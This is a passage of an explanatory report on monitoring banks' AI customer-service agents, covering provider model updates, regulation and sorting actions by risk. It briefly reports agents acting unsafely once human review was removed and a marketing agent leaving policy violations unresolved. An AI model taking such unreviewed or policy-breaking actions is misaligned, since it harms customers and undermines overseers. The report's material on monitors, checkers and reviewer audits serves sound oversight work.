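# Monitoring AI agents by the risk of their actions and after provider model updates

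## What is monitored, and who controls the model

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by taking actions through software tools. An action is one use of a tool, with its inputs, such as refunding 40 dollars to account X or looking up that account's balance. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. A large language model, a program trained on text, produces the agent's replies and its choices of what to do next. Many deployers rent that model from a provider, the company that hosts it and can change it.

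Monitoring an agent means checking, while it serves real customers, that its actions stay within the limits its deployer has set. Banks have long monitored their models this way, especially credit-scoring models, and much of their method also applies to agents. But the method relies on assumptions that do not hold for an agent running on an outside provider's model.

A bank might use a customer-service agent that answers questions in a chat and acts on customers' accounts, for instance by looking up or refunding a charge. An outside provider hosts the model that the agent runs on.

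### From a request to an action

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, deciding how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an agent repeats a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting the plan until it finishes the task or needs to check with a person.

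The loop runs as an exchange of messages between two companies' computers. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, describes it in five steps. For example, a customer might complain that the bank charged a fee twice.

1. The bank's application sends the provider a request that contains the complaint, the bank's instructions and a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here it might name the account lookup.
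3. The bank's own code runs the lookup.
4. The application sends the provider a second request with the result attached.
5. The model returns either a final reply to the customer or another tool call, perhaps a refund, and the cycle repeats.

One response can contain several tool calls, and each later call depends on the results of earlier ones. A lookup that returns the wrong month's charges can therefore lead to a refund that looks reasonable given the data the model received.

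In this arrangement, the model has no direct access to the bank's ledger. It outputs a request that the bank's software carries out, so the bank can add a check before that happens. Anthropic's own products let users choose whether to always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in any input the application already knows. For example, if an earlier step has identified the disputed order, the code should supply the order number and the refund tool should take no inputs. OpenAI presents this as design advice, but it also limits harm, because the model can't enter the wrong account number if the code supplies it. The model can still request a refund that the customer isn't owed.

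### Which parts decide what the agent does

Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment (the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach). The agent's behaviour depends on all four. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* calls this behaviour a "policy", meaning the probability of each action the agent might take in any given situation, or P(action | situation). This is a fair description of what a deployer is trying to monitor, but the deployer sees only individual actions and has to infer the probabilities from them. The same situation can also lead to different actions, because language model output is non-deterministic, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*.

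Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, concludes that testing the model alone is not enough to judge a deployed agent, because the harness, meaning the parts of the agent outside the model, also affects results. In an early example that Liu cites, developers placed GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, in a loop that worked through a problem over several rounds. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, which beat the newer GPT-4 answering in one go. A bank probably would not see a gain of that size, since short programming exercises suit repeated attempts unusually well and the models are long out of date. The harness does still seem to matter, though. Liu also describes a more recent benchmark, WildClawBench, on which results change when the harness is swapped and the tasks stay the same. A deployer that rewrites its agent's instructions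 could therefore alter the agent as much as a new model would.

Anthropic's four components leave out the provider's serving software, which sits between the bank's request and the model and matters a good deal for monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, it includes a router, which directs incoming requests; safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content; and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes. The bank has no access to any of this software.

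| Part of the agent | What it settles for the bank | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | How the agent reads a complaint and which tool call follows | Provider |
| Serving software | How requests reach the model, what the safety filters stop, how the output text takes shape | Provider |
| Instructions | When a refund is due and when to pass the customer to staff | Bank |
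| Tools and permissions | What the agent can do at all, and which actions wait for approval | Bank |
| Messages and records the agent reads | The facts of the case | Customers and the bank's own systems |

The division of control between the two companies can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in September OpenAI launched a public beta of a service in which it runs the loop itself, including the compression of long conversation histories. In October OpenAI changed how that compression works by default. A bank that buys such a service gives OpenAI control of part of its harness as well as the model. Providers can also remove settings. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom value for "temperature", a setting developers used to adjust how random the model's choice of words is.

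### Pinned versions, aliases and undisclosed changes

The bank does control the model name it writes in each request. A pinned version is a dated model release that the deployer names explicitly and that the provider says will stay the same. OpenAI calls these releases snapshots, and *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes them as a way to lock in a version so that performance and behaviour remain consistent. An alias is a model name, such as "latest", that the provider may point at a new version at any time.

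A deployer has to check the provider's documentation to learn whether a model name is pinned to one version or is an alias that moves to newer ones, because the form of the name doesn't reliably show which it is. Among Anthropic's older models, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is pinned, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated release. One generation later, Anthropic dropped the date from its names, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned even though it looks like an alias. In Google's *Gemini models*, as it stood in September 2025, gemini-2.0-flash pointed to the latest stable release and gemini-2.0-flash-001 to a specific one. Google Cloud's *Model versions* confirms that such an alias moves to each new stable version automatically.

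Providers also differ in how firmly they promise to keep a named model unchanged. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. Google wrote only that stable models "usually don't change", and that it could swap an experimental model for another without notice. Anthropic's promise does not cover the serving software, where updates occasionally cause what it calls minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly. The difference may well be minor in a chat reply, where it only alters the phrasing slightly, but it can lead an agent to issue a refund for a borderline complaint instead of asking a clarifying question.

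An undisclosed change occurs when a provider changes what it serves under a model name without announcing it. Providers announce most alias changes. OpenAI updated its alias chat-latest four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026, each time publishing a notice and recommending other models for production use. However, deployers did not choose the dates, and the notices don't help a bank if nobody there reads them.

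### How a bank monitors a credit score

A credit-scoring model, or scorecard, estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind on a loan within a set period. The bank fits the model to past loans, tests it, approves it and then leaves it unchanged. The model gives each new applicant a score, and the bank lends to those above a cut-off chosen to be "consistent with the bank's risk appetite", as the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) puts it. The bank must then wait to learn whether the score was a good one. *Validating Consumer Credit Scores in a Time of Extreme Uncertainty* (2020), from the credit bureau Experian, treats six to twelve months as a shortened window for observing results.

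Ongoing monitoring is the checking, after approval, that a model still performs as expected in live use. For scorecards, Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for British lenders, works through examples under the headings of discrimination, accuracy and stability. Discrimination here has its statistical sense: how well the score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient,

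Gini = 2A − 1,

where A is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Coin-tossing gives A = 0.5 and a Gini of zero, and a perfect ranking gives a Gini of 1. A Gini of 0.55 means that the model orders about 77.5% of such pairs correctly. Accuracy compares the default rate that the model predicted with the rate that followed. Stability asks whether today's applicants resemble those on whom the bank built the model, and lenders commonly measure it with the population stability index,

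PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where aᵢ is the share of current applicants in score band i and eᵢ the share in the original data. The index needs no loan outcomes, so it can give warning months before the Gini can.

A threshold is a value set in advance that requires a stated response when a monitored measure crosses it. A lender whose scorecard had a Gini of 0.55 at approval might commit to rebuilding the model if the Gini drops below 0.45. If the scorecard still ranks applicants well but defaults run higher than predicted, the lender can recalibrate instead, keeping the order of applicants and correcting the probabilities attached to the scores. In *When to Rebuild or When to Recalibrate Scorecards*, Jung, Thomas and So (2017) count outdated scorecards among the causes of the American subprime mortgage crisis, noting that the credit bureaus' scorecards had aged between 2001 and 2006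 but were not rebuilt until 2008.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A single threshold on the Gini works only if errors cost roughly the same. Even in lending they do not, because a loan to a future defaulter usually loses more than the refusal of a good customer. *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be* (2026) cites a 2009 result by the statistician David Hand that A, the quantity used to calculate the Gini, contains a hidden weighting of these costs that varies from model to model. A Gini of 0.55 may suit a cautious lender but be well below what a lender needs to grow among riskier borrowers. Still, a lender faces the same two kinds of error on every application and can account for both when it sets its cut-off. An agent's errors have no such common scale. An error rate averaged over all actions counts a misstated opening time and a refund to the wrong account as one mistake each, although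 the first causes a customer a wasted trip and the second loses the bank money.

Scorecard monitoring is also based on the assumption that the model changes only when its owner changes it. Jung and colleagues attribute the ageing of scorecards to changes in the population, in the economic and commercial environment, and in lenders' own policies, while the formula stays the same. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, of April 2026, lists similar changes for ongoing monitoring to take into account, including changes in products, clients and market conditions. Some banks buy their scorecards from outside firms, but they can ordinarily decide when to adopt the next version. The provider of a rented language model may make that decision instead. A rise in wrong refunds could then come from new kinds of complaint, from the bank's latest instructions or from a change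 at the provider that nobody at the bank knows about.

The last assumption is that the output is an estimate, not an act. The bank decides whether to lend by applying its own rule to the score, and its staff wrote that rule and can read it. The Federal Reserve likewise defines a model as a method that produces "quantitative estimates", and its guidance leaves agentic AI out of scope. An agent's output is the refund itself, unless the bank's software stops it. If a borrower with an estimated 3% chance of default does default, that doesn't make the score wrong, and only the record over many loans can show whether it was. But a single refund to the wrong account is already an error, and the harm may be complete before any monthly report comes out.

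Before it can monitor an agent properly, a deployer has to decide what to set the threshold on, since average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. It also has to decide what should prompt a new check, since the model can change while the deployer's own code stays the same. Triggers partly address this second problem. A trigger is an event, such as a new model version, that requires a check whatever the monitored measures show. Triggers work only for events the deployer learns about, so it has to find undisclosed changes from the agent's behaviour or its own tests.

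## What bank supervisors and AI laws say

American bank supervisors set no maximum error rate for a bank's AI agents and leave thresholds to each bank. In April 2026 they excluded agents from their main guidance on models. In November one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework that does cover agents. The OCC wrote it for its examiners, who inspect banks, and it does not bind the banks themselves. British, Singaporean and European authorities differ in what their guidance and rules cover.

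### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Model risk management is the practice, developed in banking, of testing, approving, monitoring and documenting models to prevent losses from wrong outputs. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on it in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a new text, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. The OCC announced the new text to national banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

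The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift toward a more flexible, principles-based approach. Several of the differences affect banks that rent their models.

| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only complex methods of this kind; simple arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside |
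| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |
| Size of bank | No cut-off at the Federal Reserve or the OCC | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | As often as the model's nature and importance call for |
| The vendor's part | Banks should expect vendors to monitor their own models and disclose the results to clients | No such expectation |
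| A bank that departs from the text | No assurance | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

Under the 2011 text, a bank could cite its supervisors when it asked a vendor for monitoring results. Now it has to rely on its own monitoring and whatever the vendor agrees to share.

SR 26-2 leaves performance thresholds to the bank. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies recommend outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If this reveals material errors, or persistent deviations beyond the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies suggest no figures, which fits a general policy at the OCC. Its rule on supervisory guidance, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, commits the agency to limiting "numerical thresholds or other 'bright-lines'" when describing its expectations of banks.

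How closely a bank should monitor a model depends on the model's materiality, which the agencies derive from its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on its output. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may be enough to keep a record of it and watch for conditions that would make it matter more. This works well for a scorecard that decides a whole loan portfolio, but less well for the customer-service agent, whose refunds might add up to very little in the bank's accounts even though a single refund sent to the wrong person harms a customer.

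The agencies accept that a bank may never see a vendor model's code, data or method, but say the principles still apply. They say the bank should learn what it can about the model's design and performance, then use its own monitoring and outcomes analysis to check that the model stays accurate, reliable and fit for purpose. They do not discuss vendors changing a model while the bank is using it, and they mention model changes mainly as a reason to validate more or less often.

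Validation, the independent check that a model works as intended, normally comes before first use. If an urgent business need forces a bank to start earlier, the agencies advise it to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Although the agencies had a different situation in mind, this advice also suits a bank whose provider has just replaced the model behind an alias, since that bank is also running a model it has not yet checked.

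### What footnote 3 leaves out

In one footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

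SR 26-2 can apply to only part of a single customer conversation. Suppose the bank's agent calls a statistical model to estimate the probability of fraud before refunding a disputed charge. SR 26-2 covers the fraud model but not the agent that acts on its estimate. Deleting the footnote would not fully solve this, because a refund is still not a quantitative estimate.

Despite the exclusion, the agencies reserve the power, in another footnote, to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. But the OCC and the FDIC have since narrowed how examiners use such powers. Standards they finalised in August 2026 direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A long run of small wrong refunds could hurt many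 customers without coming close to being a material financial risk, though it might still break consumer-protection law.

In the April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies also planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for views and often comes before new guidance. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) runs to 2 December, more than seven months after the April bulletin, and lists no such request.

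### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework". Super Intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. The OCC takes the term from an executive order and applies it to everything that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence. SR 26-2 still covers older kinds of model, so the OCC describes the new framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The uses it names include customer service and payments.

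The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify the risk of a use by those consequences, by the transfer of agency (how much of the decision the bank hands to the system) and by the degree of human oversight. These criteria do not include technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 would cover neither, because the first follows fixed rules and the second is generative AI.

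*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the fullest outside account of the framework. The factors it reports for assessing a use include whether a mistake can be reversed, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the agent's permissions. The OCC also offers what it calls an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The framework mostly classifies whole use cases, such as customer service. Within that one use, the bank's agent can both look up a balance and refund a charge, so a single tier would be either too strict for the lookups or too lenient for the refunds. A bank can instead apply the same factors to each class of action.

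A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC suggests choosing between these forms of oversight based on consequence, autonomy, reversibility and volume. Approval does little good if the reviewer has stopped looking carefully.

On performance monitoring, a bank may calibrate its metrics, thresholds, reporting and escalation to four things:

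- the potential consequences of the use
- the agent's autonomy
- expected variability
- the rate of change

For the customer-service agent, consequences would justify a stricter threshold for refunds than for balance lookups, and autonomy would justify a stricter one for refunds that no employee approves. Expected variability matters because the same complaint can lead the agent to different actions on different days, so a very tight threshold would raise alarms when nothing had changed. Rate of change presumably favours checking a model behind an alias more often than a pinned version. These considerations can conflict. An action that is both dangerous and highly variable needs a low tolerance for error, but is also most likely to cross a tight threshold by chance.

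According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". American supervisors have come no closer than this to saying that monitoring average performance is not enough.

The OCC comes closer to addressing provider updates than the April guidance did. It says a bank may document an agent's purpose and permissions, and assess its risk, before deployment and after a material change. Banks may need to adapt model risk management to how quickly the use changes, to non-determinism and to reliance on "third-party or continuously updated models". They may also need to repeat privacy checks when the model or the provider changes. A bank can respond to a change in these ways only if it knows the change has happened.

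The word "may" matters in these sentences because the OCC set no requirements and created no enforceable standards. Banks do not have to use the framework to assess themselves, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported from the agency's announcements. They can still read it to learn what guidance their examiners have read. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should fit their work to the size of the bank and the importance of the AI use.

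### The provider as a third party

A company that hosts a bank's model is also a supplier, and separate guidance covers suppliers. The current version, from June 2023, covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination, according to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). Banks should keep an inventory of all third-party relationships and apply more rigorous oversight to those that support "critical activities", whose failure could expose the bank to significant risk or seriously affect customers. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, refused to support the text, citing the practical tools that had supplemented the Federal Reserve's earlier guidance.

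On 11 September 2026 the agencies, joined by the regulator of credit unions, proposed a looser replacement. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares it with the 2023 guidance. The proposal drops the detailed lists of factors to consider in ongoing monitoring and in contract negotiation, when a bank might ask for notice of model changes. It also removes the critical-activities category and would have banks focus on the size and likelihood of potential harm from a relationship. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its own risks. Like the 2023 text, the proposal would be non-binding, and banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities.

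A relationship would count as higher-risk if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or would have a material likelihood of doing material harm to the bank's finances. That wording fits an outage better than an update. When a provider's servers fail, the agent stops, which is easy to notice. After an undisclosed change, the service keeps running, but the agent may refund too many charges or too few. A bank could reasonably read "disruption" to include this, particularly where wrongly handled disputes would break the law, but the test does not explicitly cover it.

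The proposal also lets a bank decide that other factors make up for information a supplier will not share. The provider of a rented language model will not hand over the weights or the serving software, so the bank's own tests of the agent's behaviour seem the most natural way to make up for that gap. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance stands for now.

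### Britain, Singapore and the European Union

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines a model more broadly. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and in effect since May 2024, covers methods with qualitative as well as quantitative output, and it has no equivalent of the American footnote. It applies in full to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. The PRA expects these banks to monitor a model against thresholds for acceptable performance based on the criteria used to test it during development, but it gives no numbers either. For vendor models, a bank should make sure that validation has met its own standards and monitor performance using its own outcomes. This obliges a bank to keep monitoring a vendor's model, but the bank still has to work out for itself when the vendor has changed it.

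In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, and said they could apply to generative AI and AI agents. An institution would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, then match its controls to the rating. Reliance resembles the OCC's transfer of agency. Complexity, however, is close to the technical sophistication that the OCC leaves out, so a bank might rate an elaborate drafting tool higher under the Singapore draft than under the OCC's approach. MAS also proposed controls for monitoring, change management and third-party risk, among other areas.

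The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but most of its relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not refunding a bank charge, so these duties probably would not apply to the customer-service agent unless the bank also used it to assess customers for credit.

For high-risk systems, the Act does require developers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The organisation using the system must monitor its operation according to the instructions for use. A bank can meet this monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law, so what the monitoring should involve is again a question for banking supervisors.

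A "substantial modification" to a system calls for a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it is made after the system enters use, was not foreseen in the original assessment, and affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a bank built a credit-assessing agent on a rented model, a model update might qualify, so the bank would have good reason to plan for updates in its first assessment. The bank could also carry heavier duties than it expected, because it may well be the system's "provider", the Act's term for whoever puts a system into service under its own name. The company that hosts the underlying general-purpose model must separately keep its technical documentation up to date for businesses that build on it. That would help a bank that checks the documentation, but it is not the same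 as advance notice of each change.

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Useful flexibility, or guesswork

Bankers and commentators disagree about whether the American exclusion helps banks. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). He was welcoming the revision as a whole, and complained that the earlier guidance predated major changes in technology. The best argument for the exclusion is based on the same problem, because detailed rules for agents written in April 2026 might have been out of date by the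 end of the year. They might also have held a small bank's balance-lookup tool to the same standard as a large bank's payment agent.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical at the current pace of progress, but says banks must face the risks regardless. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use on these systems. If so, a bank should be able to anticipate much of what examiners will ask.

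The opposing view is that examiners will form expectations anyway, and that banks will discover them only during an examination. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April text leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about supervision, and since few companies sold generative AI in 2021, almost any later number of suits would look like a large increase. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) makes the more relevant point that the risks of agents extend beyond traditional model risk, so extending the old guidance to cover them would not have been enough.

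Events since April give the second view some support. By June, examiners had started asking about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cited Reuters. In October, six people familiar with the matter said regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Banks had therefore been answering questions about their use of AI for months before the OCC published its framework.

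Banks may also have to answer to more than one set of examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A state-chartered bank might prepare from that document, while a national bank might use the OCC's. The position could change again if Congress listens to state attorneys general, who want it to move in the opposite direction from the agencies that left agents out (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

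The complaint about guesswork is weaker now than it was in April, at least for national banks. The OCC links controls to consequences and takes an interest in rare harmful events, so these banks can set their thresholds accordingly. The complaint still holds for provider updates. The OCC suggests a fresh assessment after a material change, but a bank whose model alias moves to a new version overnight has little to help it decide whether the change was material. An update that slightly rewords replies about opening hours might not be material, but one that makes the agent more likely to grant refunds probably is, even if the agent's overall accuracy stays the same.

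## Why average accuracy misleads, and how to sort actions by risk

Suppose the bank's customer-service agent makes 90,000 account lookups, sends 9,000 customer messages and issues 1,000 refunds each month. It gets 1% of the lookups and messages wrong, and 0.1% of the refunds. After the provider updates the model, the error rate falls to 0.5% for lookups, stays at 1% for messages and rises to 2% for refunds. Accuracy over all 100,000 actions improves from 99.0% to 99.4%, so the update would look like a success to anyone who checked only the average.

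The bank's losses per error, by contrast, are smallest for lookups and largest for refunds. Assume that a wrong lookup costs $0.10 on average, a wrong message $20 and a wrong refund $2,000. These costs include staff time, compensation and harm to the customer, as well as money the bank can't recover.

| Action | Monthly volume | Cost per error | Errors before | Loss before | Errors after | Loss after |
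|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 90,000 | $0.10 | 900 | $90 | 450 | $45 |
| Messages | 9,000 | $20 | 90 | $1,800 | 90 | $1,800 |
| Refunds | 1,000 | $2,000 | 1 | $2,000 | 20 | $40,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 991 | $3,890 | 560 | $41,845 |

The agent makes 431 fewer errors a month, and they cost almost eleven times as much. The calculation behind the table is

L = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × cᵢ,

where L is the expected monthly loss and, for each class of action i, nᵢ is the volume, pᵢ the error rate and cᵢ the average cost of an error. The average error rate, Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ, uses the same volumes and error rates but leaves out the costs. If the lookup error rate rises by one percentage point, average accuracy falls by 0.9 points and the bank loses another 90 dollars. The same rise for refunds lowers average accuracy by only 0.01 points and costs 20,000 dollars. In fact, the improvement in lookups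 is large enough that the agent could get 45% of its refunds wrong before average accuracy fell below its old level.

The cost figures are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The update removes 450 wrong lookups and adds 19 wrong refunds, so it does more harm than good if a wrong refund costs more than about 24 times as much as a wrong lookup. In the example, a wrong refund costs 20,000 times as much.

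High-stakes actions also seem to be rare in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and the model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. If all of those had been wrong, average accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share of irreversible actions could be quite different at a bank.

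### What makes an action risky

Estimating a separate cost for every action would take a lot of guesswork. A bank can instead sort actions into a few classes by asking the same questions about each.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital industry regulator, IMDA, separates factors that affect the impact of a failure from those that affect its likelihood. In the loss formula, impact corresponds to the cost c and likelihood to the error rate p. A bank should set an action's class by impact alone and then measure the error rate in use. If the class also depended on likelihood, wire transfers could drop into a lower class because a model handled them well, and the bank would watch them less closely.

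The size of the harm is the most obvious factor, whether in money moved or data exposed. Reversibility matters almost as much. IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, with an email it has already sent to someone outside the organisation. IMDA adds that changes that create further obligations, such as a contract or a sale, can be hard to reverse.

The risk of an action also depends on who bears the harm. A bank that counts only its own losses will underrate an error that leaves a customer unable to pay rent. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how far other systems depend on the thing changed as separate sources of risk.

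Neither IMDA nor Shang and colleagues list the time before someone notices an error, but a bank should probably include it when it sorts actions by risk. The bank can correct a wrong postal address in seconds if the customer points it out during the chat, but if nobody notices for three weeks, a stranger may already have opened the customer's mail.

Permissions limit the worst an action can do. A lookup is low-risk if the bank's software restricts it to the logged-in customer, but an agent that can open any account could reveal one customer's finances to another. In Anthropic's data, a group of calls that retrieved patients' medical records had a higher average risk score (4.4 out of 10) than calls that installed fixes in live web applications (3.6), even though retrieving a record changes nothing.

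The last factor is whether a person approves the action first. If reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong refunds, the average cost of a wrong refund the agent proposes falls from 2,000 dollars to about 200, plus the reviewers' time. If they start approving everything without checking, the cost returns to 2,000 dollars even though the agent hasn't changed.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges approval by what reviewers do, including how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. A bank could place an action in a lower risk class because someone approves it, but only while such evidence supports doing so.

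Removing approval may be riskier than it looks, because agents don't reliably become more careful to compensate. Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios so that actions took effect without prior review, then tested 20 models on them. Of the cases the models had handled safely in the original version, 52.3% became unsafe.

### Four classes and ten actions

The scheme below applies these factors to ten actions that a bank might let a customer-service agent take.

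| Class | Typical cost of an error | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under $1 | Look up the logged-in customer's balance; search the bank's fee policy |
| Moderate | $1 to $100 | Send a message explaining a fee; change a postal address; send a replacement card |
| Serious | $100 to $10,000 | Refund a charge of up to $2,500; block a card |
| Severe | Over $10,000, or harm that money can't repair | Refund a larger charge; pay a new recipient; change the phone number that receives security codes |

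The middle two classes each span a factor of 100, so a bank needs only a rough estimate of the cost. If an action seems to fall between two classes, the higher one is the safer choice. In the example, the agent's lookups are classed as minor, its messages as moderate and its refunds as serious. It takes no severe actions, so its loss calculation has only three terms.

The same questions can determine how much freedom the agent gets. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. For the next 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

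Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting someone access usually means changing a permission. The company may have a good reason, but such short labels are hard for different people to apply consistently. A bank should write down what each action can reach and any limit on its size.

### Amounts, sequences and customers

The refund tool shows why a class can't always apply to a whole tool. One wrong refund of 40,000 dollars would cost as much as all 20 wrong refunds in the month after the update. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small models that can hand over individual steps, assigns a risk tier to each call based partly on its inputs. A filtered deletion can therefore be in a lower tier than an unfiltered bulk deletion with the same tool.

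The bank's software can do the same by reading the amount before it carries out a refund. A limit on single refunds isn't enough, because three refunds of 2,000 dollars to one customer would each count only as serious. The limit should also apply to the total refunded to a customer over, say, a week.

A sequence of actions can do more harm than any one of them. Changing a postal address and sending a replacement card are both moderate-risk actions, but a fraudster who persuades the agent to do both, in that order, receives the customer's new card.

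In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated checkers notice such cases. They wrote 100 workflows in which the final action broke company policy only because of earlier events, and paired each with a compliant workflow that ended in the same action. A checker that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations. A checker that also worked out the current state of the workflow, such as which approvals were missing and what data a draft contained, caught 96%. The gap was similarly large with each of five language models as the checker.

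A rule-based safeguard that read the earlier steps but didn't work out this state still missed 92% of the violations. Cong and colleagues designed the final actions to look innocent, so these figures don't show how common such sequences are in practice.

They also audited an online retailer's marketing agent over four weeks. It completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of outcomes broke policy, but its residual risk, their measure of unresolved violations, was 0.61. That measure includes actions that would have broken policy but hadn't yet caused harm, so it isn't a count of incidents. The result also comes from a single company.

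The checks cost about 0.28 cents per action, or roughly 280 dollars a month for the bank's 100,000 actions. A bank could start with a simpler rule, such as treating a replacement card as severe for 30 days after an address change.

The risk of some actions depends on the customer. Blocking a card is a nuisance for someone with two others, but it could leave a traveller with no way to pay for a hotel. The bank can raise an action's risk class when its records show that a customer is especially vulnerable to harm from it, though those records will be incomplete. If an action could badly hurt a minority of customers, it is safer to base its class on the harm to them.

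### Missed actions, and what to count

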